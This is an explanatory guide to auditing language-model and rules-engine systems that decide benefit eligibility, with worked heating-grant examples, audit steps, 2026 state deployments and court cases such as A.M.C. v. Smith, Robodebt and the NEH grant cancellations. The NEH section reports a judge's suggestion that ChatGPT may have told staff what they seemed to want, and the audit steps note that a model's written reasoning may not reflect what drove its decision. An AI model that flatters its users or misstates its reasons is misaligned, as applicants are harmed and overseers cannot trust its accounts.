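# Auditing language models that decide eligibility from free text

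## What these systems decide and where errors enter

Public benefits, insurance plans and grants come with written conditions, and an eligibility decision determines whether a particular person meets them. Caseworkers usually make that decision by comparing an application, letters, pay stubs and medical notes with the rules. Computers have done part of this work for decades, but mostly with information that someone had already typed into a form. A language model, an AI system that learns to read and write from large amounts of text, can work directly from the letters and notes. Agencies and companies have started to use these models on case files, and at least one US state has developed an AI tool that drafts the decision.

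Auditing such a system means checking that it applies the right rules to the right facts, combines them correctly, treats groups alike and reports the actual reasons for its decisions. Counting correct decisions is only part of an audit, because a system can misread one applicant's letter and still decide correctly, while the same misreading can lead it to wrongly deny the next applicant a benefit.

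### A rule and a letter

An *attribute* is a fact about the applicant that an eligibility rule depends on, such as age or monthly income. A *criterion* is a single test on one or more attributes, such as "income is at most $1,800 a month". *Composition* is the step that combines the results of the criteria into one decision, using the words AND, OR and UNLESS. AND requires both criteria to hold, OR requires at least one, and UNLESS introduces an exception that changes or cancels what came before it. If a rule offers alternatives, each set of criteria that would make a person eligible is a *route*.

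The new work rules in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, combine alternative requirements with exemptions. According to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements*, adults must either study at least part-time or spend at least 80 hours a month on work or other qualifying activities, unless they are exempt, for example because they are "medically frail". As of March 2026, 21 states had not defined that term.

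A smaller, invented rule makes the mechanics easier to follow. A heating grant goes to residents who meet these conditions:

```
(age is 60 or over OR receives a disability benefit)
AND monthly income is at most $1,800,
    UNLESS medical costs exceed $300 a month,
    when the income limit is $2,200
```

One applicant, a resident, writes that she is 58, gets a disability benefit, has $1,950 a month, spends $90 a week on prescriptions and lives with her sister, who is 63.

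| Attribute | Value from the letter | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | resident | is a resident | met |
| Age | 58 | 60 or over | not met |
| Disability benefit | yes | receives one | met |
| Medical costs | $90 a week, or $390 a month | more than $300 a month | met, so the limit is $2,200 |
| Monthly income | $1,950 | at most $2,200 | met |

The applicant is eligible. She fails the age criterion but can qualify through her disability benefit instead. Her income is $150 above the ordinary limit, so the decision depends on her prescription costs, which are $390 a month ($90 a week times 52 weeks, divided by 12 months).

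### Four places where errors enter

Errors can enter during *extraction*, when the system finds the value of an attribute in free text. Suppose it mistakes the $90 for a monthly sum. Her medical costs then fall short of $300, the limit stays at $1,800, and the system denies her the grant. This is a *wrongful denial*, or false negative, because she is eligible. Accepting someone who is ineligible is a *wrongful approval*, or false positive.

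Now suppose the system gets the prescriptions right but mistakes the sister's age for the applicant's, and so wrongly marks the age criterion as met. The decision does not change, because the disability benefit already satisfies that half of the rule. This is a *masked error*, a mistake in an intermediate step that leaves the final decision correct. An audit that scores only final decisions will count the case as a success. But the same mistake would wrongly approve a 58-year-old with the same income and prescriptions, no disability benefit, and a sister old enough to meet the age criterion.

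A system can read every fact correctly and still apply the wrong rule. If the higher income limit had been $1,900 last year, a system still using that year's policy manual would refuse the applicant.

**The comparison with a threshold.** Costs that "exceed $300" do not include costs of exactly $300, so a system that treats the phrase as "$300 or more" will wrongly give some people the higher limit. Her letter cannot reveal this error because $390 qualifies under either reading. An auditor needs a test case with costs of exactly $300.

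Errors can enter when the system combines the rule's conditions. If the rule requires either old age or a disability benefit but the system requires both, it refuses the applicant. It also refuses her if it drops the rule's UNLESS clause.

Several of these mistakes lead to the same refusal, often with the same explanation that the applicant's income is too high, but they need different repairs. One system needs to read weekly and monthly amounts more accurately, another needs a current manual, and a third needs to apply exceptions correctly. If an audit records only that the applicant was wrongly denied, the agency won't know which repair to make.

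Sometimes neither yes nor no is correct. If she had written only that she "spends $90 on prescriptions", without giving a time period, the right response would be *abstention*, where the system marks the facts as insufficient and either requests more information or refers the case to a person.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, one model receives the letter and the rules and returns a decision in a single pass. Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals comes close to this. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the Google-run system reviews everything from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling, which a referee, the official who hears the appeal, must sign. In trials on old appeals, it sometimes got the rule wrong by referring to the wrong Nevada law, and got the facts wrong by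 failing to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed.

Nevada's contract with Google requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the decision correct, so a masked error counts as a success. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation itself, credits the tool with cutting turnaround by up to 75% and with more consistent application of the law. Those claims deserve little weight because in March 2026 the agency was still preparing to put the tool into use.

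In the second design, the model only extracts facts, and ordinary code makes the decision. For the heating grant, the model would return five values (resident, 58, yes, $390, $1,950), and a few lines of code would determine eligibility from them. Mello and Nagireddy, whose proposals appear in Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, consider language models good at pulling specific facts out of a scanned pay stub or a clinician's handwritten notes, but riskier for tasks that involve subjective judgment. The main benefit for an auditor is being able to check the extracted values. If the model misreads medical costs as $90, the error is visible in the record. Code handles comparison and composition, so a mistake there affects everyone in the same position the same way, and a programmer can fix it once. However, the decision ignores any relevant information in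 the letter for which the code has no field.

The third design uses the model earlier, to draft code from the policy text. People check the draft, and the code then decides cases. Someone or something still has to supply the facts of each case. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) explains that checking matters because the code becomes the policy most citizens experience, and gaps can arise at each stage between the policy's intent and the finished program. But people can read the code before it decides any cases. The method in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) turns legal provisions into Python code so that lawyers and compliance officers can inspect it and run small automatic tests on it.

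Early trials of this third design gave mixed results. For the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Georgetown University researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on seven states' policies for Medicaid and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit. Digital Government Hub's summary reports better code when the instructions were detailed and the policy logic was simple. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model can draft.

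The design that makes the fewest mistakes seems to depend on the model. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared close variants of all three designs on tax cases. Smaller models that reason at length performed solidly when they solved the cases directly, as did smaller chat models when they saw worked examples and translated the cases into a logic program. When the models also had to translate part of the statute, without examples, the smaller ones solved no more than a handful of cases, while OpenAI's o3 did better than it did with any other method. The ranking of these mid-2025 models may no longer hold, but an agency has reason to test more than one design before choosing.

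### Rules engines and flagging tools

Many of the systems in benefits offices that the press calls AI are *rules engines*, programs in which people have written out the criteria by hand and which work on data fields instead of reading free text. Examples are the Tennessee Medicaid system behind the TennCare ruling and MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in 2013 to look for fraud. Such code is easier to inspect than a language model, but that helps only if someone inspects it. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) recounts that MiDAS averaged a person's whole income where it should have looked at individual paychecks, and treated any discrepancy as fraud. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud cases and found no fraud in 93% of them.

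A *flagging tool* picks out cases for a caseworker to review and leaves the decision to that person. Nevada's food assistance programme uses a product from the software company SAS that gives possible errors a risk score. A flag can still hurt an applicant by delaying a payment or leading a busy caseworker to suspect that something is wrong. Flagging tools can be built on different technologies. Michigan's SNAP case reader, for example, only flags cases but runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for generative AI and other machine learning. An auditor therefore has to establish both what technology processes the file and how its output affects the applicant.

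### The steps of an audit

1. Establish what the law requires of the decision and of the notice that explains it.
2. Write the rules as code and have experts check it. This *answer key* computes the correct result for any test case.
3. Choose the test cases and work out how many the audit needs. Experts confirm the attribute values in each one, and these become its *verified facts*.
4. Give the system the free text and compare the values it extracts with the verified facts.
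5. Give the system the verified facts in place of the letter. Any mistake that remains lies in the rule, the comparison or the composition.
6. Check whether the stated reasons produced the decision. Many models write out steps before they answer, and this *written reasoning* may not match what drove the result. A *paired test* helps here: two versions of one case differ in a single detail, such as the sister's age, and the auditor looks for a change in the decision.
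7. Where the auditor can run the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, examine the *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it processes the text.
8. Compare results across groups of applicants.
9. Test the people who review the output as well as the software, decide whether to release the system, and test again when the rules or the model change.

The order of the steps matters because early mistakes cause errors in later steps. If an auditor's answer key contains last year's income limit, the auditor will mark correct decisions as wrong and may then look for a reading problem that does not exist.

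### Where US states use AI in late 2026

In SNAP, states mostly use AI to look for errors before they pay. An official told Michigan state senators in March 2026 that the state's tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes the same official as saying that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 per read. Some of these may not be real errors. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* points out that the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case by mistake. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has requested records, partly to learn how the tool handles complicated applications and those from people writing in a second language.

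Nevada spent about $1 million on the SAS product. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that staff still make the decisions. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes a different kind of tool, piloted by the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic. The tool uses the Claude model to answer caseworkers' policy questions with cited sources, and leaves eligibility decisions to them.

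Medicaid agencies' use of AI was mostly still at the planning stage when Tolbert, Diana and colleagues surveyed them between January and March for *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (2026). Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) intended to use AI for the work rules, and 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted it to process documents and match data. New Mexico, for example, will use it to help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*.

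Missouri's social services department told The Beacon (2026) that AI may summarise files and identify missing documents, and that the system can approve someone automatically when data matching confirms that the person meets the work rules. A state employee must review the complete file before any adverse action. This guards against wrongful denials more than wrongful approvals, and the protection depends on the quality of the employee's review.

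The work rules take effect on January 1, 2027, but in November the federal government allowed states to wait until July 1 before they deny or remove anyone for not meeting them, as PBS News' *U.S. gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reported. States that take the option can use those six months to test an eligibility system on real cases before errors in applying the work rules can deprive anyone of coverage.

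Unemployment insurance has the widest range of uses. Nevada's appeals tool comes closest to making decisions. Kansas's rebuilt system includes "auto-adjudication", but PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) does not identify the technology, which could well be a rules engine. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start a claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Colorado has piloted a tool that suggests follow-up questions to adjudicators.

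### Why the 2025 law pushes states towards AI

The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the benefits, depending on the rate. The national rate is above 10%, and Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states could owe a share based on their 2025 figures. For a state whose residents receive $2 billion a year in benefits, a 10% share is $200 million. By comparison, $1 million is a small amount to risk on software, even if there is little evidence that it works.

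States may find it hard to tell afterwards whether the software worked. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that what a state owes will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone, so one good year is weak evidence. Congress also delayed the charge by up to two years for states with particularly high error rates, which weakens the pressure where errors are most common.

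Cost-sharing explains less outside SNAP. In Medicaid, the same law adds to states' workload by requiring them to check adults subject to the work rules at least every six months. State officials told Tolbert and colleagues that new penalties for improper payments might make them more cautious about the data they accept. Nevada became interested in using AI for unemployment appeals after the pandemic created a backlog.

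The SNAP error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongly rejected applicants, so an audit should look for those rejections too. If the heating grant were measured the same way, wrongly refusing the woman with the $90 prescriptions would not change the state's error rate, but approving a neighbour whose income was $50 over the limit could raise it.

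## What courts have found wrong with automated benefits decisions

In the United States, the main constitutional check on benefits decisions is *due process*, which bars the government from taking a person's property without fair procedures. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a kind of property for people who qualify for them by law. New York City had let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments. The court ruled that this was not enough for people who might have nothing else to live on. Before stopping payments, the city had to give recipients its reasons and hold a hearing where they could speak, present evidence and question witnesses against them. Whoever decided the case had to rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing.

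In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court declined to require an evidentiary hearing before the government stops Social Security disability benefits. It weighed how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. An audit can supply evidence for this weighing, such as the rate of wrongful denials and the share that human reviewers catch.

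Due process does not guarantee a correct decision, so an agency that misreads one letter has not necessarily violated the Constitution if it explains the refusal and corrects the mistake on appeal. The explanation matters because the applicant may need it to find the mistake. Suppose the heating-grant system reads the applicant's $90 a week in medical costs as $90 a month. She can see the mistake at once if the notice lists "medical costs: $90 a month", but if the only reason given is that her income is too high, she may check her income, find the figure correct and give up.

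### Tennessee's Medicaid system

The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in A.M.C. v. Smith, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, is one of the most detailed rulings on an automated eligibility system. People who had lost coverage under TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, brought the class action. TennCare serves about 1.7 million people and since 2019 has used the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), a rules engine that the consulting firm Deloitte built and maintains. TEDS can decide a case without a person taking part.

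TennCare has more than 40 eligibility categories, and each one is a separate route to coverage. Several of them protect people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for elderly and disabled people with low incomes. Two of these categories treat income very differently:

- "Disabled Adult Child" covers people who became disabled before the age of 22 and lost SSI because they started to receive Social Security on a parent's record, or because that benefit rose. TennCare does not count their Social Security income.
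- "Pickle", which takes its name from a federal amendment, covers people who would still qualify for SSI if the agency ignored the cost-of-living increases in their Social Security since they lost it. TennCare ignores only those increases.

A hypothetical woman receives $1,300 a month in Social Security, $150 of it from cost-of-living increases since she lost SSI. Under the Pickle rule, TennCare counts $1,150 of her income, which puts her over the $914 limit, but under the Disabled Adult Child rule it counts none, so she meets the limit.

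Michael Hill, one of the plaintiffs, qualified as a Disabled Adult Child. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category instead, disregarded too little of his income and began terminating his coverage. He was over the Pickle limit, so the comparison was correct, but TEDS had applied it to the wrong category and did not detect that he still qualified under another. TennCare conceded the error in April 2020, after his sister and a team of lawyers spent almost a year on appeals.

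Missing data caused much of the trouble. TEDS relied on indicators, which are markers in a person's records that prompt a check for a category. For several months after the launch, it did not consistently load indicators for the Pickle category. TennCare did not properly load those for Disabled Adult Child, or for a similar category for widows and widowers, until April 2023. Staff could look for the indicators elsewhere in the data but did not do so consistently.

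A related failure affected Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease. She was receiving SSI, which automatically qualifies a person for TennCare, but TEDS did not recognise this. TennCare sent her a questionnaire with no question about SSI, then told her she was not in any group it covered. TennCare later backdated her coverage, but by then she had gone two months without it and had avoided treatment because she could not pay.

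TennCare argued that TEDS did consider every category, because its program worked through all of them in order. It blamed the mistakes on inaccurate data, workers' errors and other defects. The court rejected this argument, finding that TennCare had functionally ignored some categories and that the agency "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". Because the neglected categories were for disabled people, the court also found a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

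An auditor can test for this kind of error with made-up applicants who qualify through exactly one route. For the heating grant, one would be 58 with a disability benefit, and another 63 without one. The auditor should delete the disability field from the first applicant's record but leave the benefit in her letter. A system that treats the empty field as "no" will refuse her, while a sound one will find the benefit in the letter or ask about it.

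### Notices and appeals in Tennessee

TEDS assembled its notices from a template, using if-then statements to choose the wording. Every notice said that TennCare had looked at "different kinds of coverage" before deciding. Hill's sister took this to mean that the agency had considered whether he qualified as a Disabled Adult Child. The court found this statement misleading because TEDS could not reliably evaluate some coverage categories.

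Until December 2022, termination notices from TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, cited a 95-page chapter of regulations instead of the specific rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received these notices. The official who oversees eligibility at TennCare admitted that federal law required a specific citation, and explained that the agency had put other system changes first. TennCare argued that a plain-English explanation made up for the vague citation, but the court disagreed and held that the notices violated both due process and the Medicaid Act.

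Given these findings, an auditor should test the notice as well as the decision. For each sentence in a notice, the auditor should look for the matching event in the system's log. If the agency claims to have considered the disability route, the log should show that the system had the necessary facts and tested them. Checking whether the stated reason produced the decision is harder and needs separate tests.

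The court also held that TennCare violated due process and the Medicaid Act through its policy of closing appeals without a hearing when its lawyers saw no "valid factual dispute". Samantha Turner appealed the denials for two of her children, arguing that they must be eligible because she, her husband and their third child were. A defect in TEDS had caused both denials, but TennCare closed the appeals because she had not identified a mistake in the way it required.

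TennCare violated due process in three further ways. It did not state in its notices that it would accept a late appeal for a good reason. It did not tell people that they had 90 days after losing coverage to send in missing information. And it refused to excuse a late appeal when the person's only evidence was their own report that the notice never arrived. DiJuana Davis's case shows how a notice could fail to arrive. TennCare had merged her records with those of another family that had the same case number in the old system, and then sent her mail to the wrong address. When she didn't reply, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. An auditor should therefore test the system with two applicants who have similar names or the same old case number, and check that it keeps their facts and addresses separate.

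The plaintiffs lost some of their claims. The court rejected their claim that a notice must explain why the person fails every category, but only because they had offered no argument for it, so the ruling does not settle how much a notice must cover. It also rejected their claims that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people, because one existed "even if in name only", and that its in-person help was inadequate. They lost two challenges to the wording about hearings, which they had barely argued. They also lost on the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, because the federal government had temporarily waived it.

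### How much the appeals reveal

Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84%, in the person's favour without a hearing. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often TEDS was wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they believe they qualify, and some may have won by sending documents that the agency did not have when it made the decision. The figure also leaves out everyone who lost coverage and never appealed.

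The plaintiffs' own expert, Peter Blanck, had a similar problem. He had studied how TennCare accommodates disabled people and concluded that its systems were inadequate. The court excluded his testimony, partly because he had not drawn a random sample of cases and seemed to have used only sources the plaintiffs selected. Complaints and appeals are good places to find out what kinds of errors exist, but to estimate how common those errors are, an auditor needs a random sample of all decisions, including unchallenged ones.

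After the ruling, the judge ordered mediation before deciding on relief, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid*. Under the *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), the ruling is not a final judgment, and the time to appeal starts only when the court enters a final judgment. If mediation fails, the court will hold a hearing on relief, and appeals may follow, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. A higher court could still overturn some of the holdings.

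### Income from the wrong period

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the government's tax records held annual figures. When a person did not supply payslips, the software could divide the annual income evenly across the year and treat the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

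Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they failed to declare A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. The tax figure and the division are correct, but it is a mistake to treat the average as evidence of what the person earned in a particular fortnight.

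In Amato v Commonwealth (2019), the Australian government conceded that averaged income data was not a lawful basis for the welfare debt it had claimed under the Robodebt scheme, and the Federal Court made its orders by consent. When the same court approved a class settlement in Prygodicz v Commonwealth (2021), it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

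A suitable paired test gives two applicants the same annual income, but one earns it evenly over the year and the other earns it in a few months. If the rule concerns monthly income, the system should be able to reach different decisions for them. If it has only the annual figure, it should request monthly figures.

Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar averaging error, but the lawsuits about it concerned how little chance people had to respond to fraud accusations. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), the plaintiffs alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and that the system automatically found fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. A federal appeals court let the due process claim against agency officials go ahead. At that early stage the court had to assume the allegations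 were true, so it did not decide whether the system had worked this way.

In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for money if it had taken their property without due process. A faulty system can therefore cost an agency more than the benefits it wrongly withheld.

Fraud requires intent to mislead, so a wrong number alone doesn't prove it. An auditor of a fraud-detection tool should include test applicants whose figures differ for innocent reasons, such as an employer reporting a payment late, and others who never respond. Silence may justify another attempt to reach an applicant, but it doesn't establish what the applicant intended.

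The English case R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions also concerned the timing of income, but in this case the software followed the regulations. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes in Britain, depends on the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson's employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When that day fell earlier because of a weekend, two months' wages could be counted in one assessment period and none in the next. Her benefit varied from month to month as a result, and she lost money over the year because she could not use the allowance for earnings in a period without wages.

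The High Court ruled for Johnson and three other single mothers in 2019 because it found that the government had misread the regulations. The Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's reading in 2020 but still ruled for the women, holding that the minister's failure to make an exception for this predictable problem was irrational.

In the Johnson case, testing against an answer key would have found no errors, because a key built from the regulations would have matched every payment the benefit system made. To find the problem, an auditor has to change something that should not matter and see whether the result changes. In the heating-grant example, the applicant's $1,950 for May might reach her bank on June 1, and her June payment on June 30. A system that adds up each month's deposits would record $3,900 for June and refuse her. If the written rule requires that result, the auditor should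 take the problem to the agency's policy staff, since better software will not solve it.

### Formulas that people could not challenge

Two US cases concern how much care a person receives, which agencies often calculate after deciding that the person is eligible. In K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), a federal judge examined a formula that Idaho used to set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had built the formula from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. The judge found the formula unreliable and held that it violated due process. Participants could not effectively contest a budget without knowing how the state had calculated it.

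An auditor should therefore trace the numbers in the system back to the data or the law they came from. The auditor should also give someone outside the agency an applicant's notice and file, and ask that person to work out why the system decided as it did. If an informed outsider can't do it, the applicant probably can't either.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and gave each group a set number of hours. In Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the department had not given the public proper notice of it. The court did not rule on whether the algorithm estimated people's needs well.

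Ledgerwood matters for language models because a prompt can add a rule without anyone noticing. For example, if a programmer tells the heating-grant model to accept medical costs only when the applicant attaches receipts, and the law doesn't require receipts, the programmer has created a new condition. An auditor should match every condition in the prompt, the code and the policy manual with a legal provision in force on the date of the decision.

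### A one-line prompt and 1,057 grants

A May 2026 ruling involves a language model, though it concerns humanities grants rather than benefits. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the government acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants in April 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, had chosen which grants to cancel.

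The administration wanted to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already rated the agency's grants for their connection to DEI. Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

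ChatGPT labeled a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts as related to DEI, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It gave the same label to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. By McMahon's count, the government identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI in this way and cancelled them for that reason alone.

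These answers had several possible causes. The phrase "at all" encourages a yes for even a faint connection. Without a definition of DEI, ChatGPT had to decide what the term covers, and the descriptions left out most of what the applicants had written. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the staff wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the question's wording may be enough to explain the results. Newer models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of early 2025, but they would still have to guess what an undefined term means.

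The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She found no evidence of meaningful review. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant. NEH's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the cancellation notices, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

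McMahon ruled that the government had violated the grantees' freedom of speech by targeting a viewpoint, that it had violated their constitutional right to equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Equal protection also applies to benefits decisions, and it would matter if a system treated people differently because of race or sex. The other two holdings do not carry over to an ordinary benefits decision, because someone who asks for help with heating is not expressing a viewpoint that the agency wants to suppress, and a benefits agency normally has the legal power to decide who qualifies.

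The court certified a class of affected grantees and ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, according to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

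The case is useful to benefits agencies mainly for its account of the facts. The same weaknesses could easily appear in an eligibility system. An agency might ask a model whether an applicant has "high medical costs" when the rule requires costs of more than $300 a month, or give it a caseworker's two-line summary instead of the letter. Medicaid's exemption for "medically frail" people carries the same risk in states that have not defined the term.

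An auditor can run the same cases with and without the legal definition, and with the summary and then the full file, and compare the decisions. The test set should include people who plainly do not meet the criterion, because a model that approves nearly everyone will look accurate if most people in the set do meet it. The auditor should also count how often staff reverse the model's answers. If they reverse none in a thousand cases, the model could be excellent, or staff could be failing to check its answers.

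### What changes with a language model

All of these cases except the humanities grants involve conventional software, whose faults tend to repeat in the same way. A language model may read "$90 a week" correctly in one letter and misread it in another that words the same fact differently. It may also give different answers to the same letter on different days. An auditor therefore needs to test several wordings of each case and run each one more than once.

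The Tennessee plaintiffs could bring a class action partly because the same software and notices affected thousands of people. If a language model misreads letters in many different ways, the people affected may find it harder to show that they share a problem, and therefore to sue as a class. The agency's own testing would then matter more, because courts would be less likely to discover the errors.

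Records also become more important when an agency uses a language model. Someone can read the code of a rules engine years later, but a model's decision may depend on a prompt that staff have since rewritten or a version that the vendor has withdrawn. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its official record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or the criteria for choosing grants. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. For every decision, an agency should store the prompt, the rules, the applicant's documents, the model version and the answer. An auditor can check this by picking an old case at random and trying to reconstruct the decision.

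Language models could also make faulty notices harder to recognize. TEDS sent people vague, standard sentences, and a careful reader could see that they explained very little. A model can write a clear paragraph about an applicant's income and prescriptions that satisfies the reader but gives the wrong reason for the decision.

A language model might have done better in one case, that of Patrick Guyton, another plaintiff in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. He qualified for TennCare both as a Disabled Adult Child and through a programme for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2023 a worker looked for his indicator in the usual place, did not find it and assumed he belonged in a different category. TennCare then sent a questionnaire that had no question about the disability programme. His mother wrote the information in the margin, on the advice of a call-centre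 worker, and faxed supporting documents. TennCare still sent a notice ending his coverage, and reversed the decision only after she appealed.

TEDS had no field for a note in the margin. A language model could have read it if the agency had scanned the page and sent it to the model with the faxed documents. An auditor should test this by putting a decisive fact in a margin, an attachment or the last line of a long letter and checking whether the system finds it.

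| Case | What went wrong | Outcome | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.M.C. v. Smith (Tennessee, 2024) | TEDS lacked data for some categories, and notices claimed a full review | Violations of due process, the Medicaid Act and disability law; no final judgment as of the September 2024 order | Use applicants who qualify by only one route; delete a data field; compare the notice with the log |
| Robodebt (Australia, 2019–2023) | Software treated average income as actual fortnightly income | Government conceded the point in court; inquiry condemned the scheme | Give two applicants the same annual income, earned evenly and unevenly |
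| Cahoo and Bauserman (Michigan, 2019 and 2022) | Plaintiffs alleged automatic findings of fraud without a fair chance to respond | Courts let due process claims proceed and allowed suits for money | Include innocent discrepancies and people who do not reply |
| R (Johnson) (England, 2020) | Two paydays fell in one assessment period | Failure to make an exception was irrational | Move the payday by a day or two |
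| K.W. v. Armstrong (Idaho, 2016) | State built a budget formula from poor data | Violation of due process | Trace numbers to their source; ask an outsider to explain a decision |
| Ledgerwood (Arkansas, 2017) | State adopted an algorithm without proper public notice | Court upheld a temporary order against its use | Match every condition in the system with a law in force |
| ACLS v. NEH (New York, 2026) | Staff used an undefined term and short descriptions, with no meaningful review | Violations of free speech and equal protection; no legal authority | Add the definition and the full file; include clear negatives; count reversals |

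## Turning the written rules into an answer key

An answer key that contains only final decisions cannot reveal a masked error, such as confusing the heating-grant applicant's age with her sister's. If the key also records that she fails the age criterion, the auditor will notice when the system marks it as met. When a decision is wrong and only the result for medical costs differs from the key, the auditor knows to examine how the system handled that criterion.

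Computing these results from the verified facts with code is faster than having experts work them out by hand for each test case, and it avoids the risk that experts will treat similar cases differently.

### Writing the key

The experts start by collecting the statute, the regulations and the agency's manual, since each may contain conditions that the others lack. For example, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on looking for part-time work while receiving unemployment benefits are in regulations or policy documents, not in the statute. Statutes can also contain old law. Michigan's still includes a benefit formula that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The experts should therefore note the period in which each provision applies. If the manual contains a condition with no basis in the law,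 they should report it to the agency and leave it out of the key.

Next they list every attribute, with its unit and the period it covers. For the heating grant, the list might look like this:

| Attribute | Unit | Period | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | yes or no | date of application | Does a temporary stay count? |
| Age | whole years | date of application | What if she turns 60 before the decision? |
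| Disability benefit | yes or no | month of application | Does an approved benefit count before the first payment? |
| Medical costs | dollars a month | month of application | How do weekly costs convert to monthly ones? |
| Income | dollars a month | month of application | Before or after tax? |

These details can change decisions. Someone who spends $72 a week on prescriptions spends $288 a month if the experts count a month as four weeks, but $312 if they multiply by 52 and divide by 12. Only $312 is above the $300 threshold.

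The experts then write each criterion on its own line and combine them at the end:

```
resident    = lives in the area
old_enough  = age >= 60
disability  = receives a disability benefit
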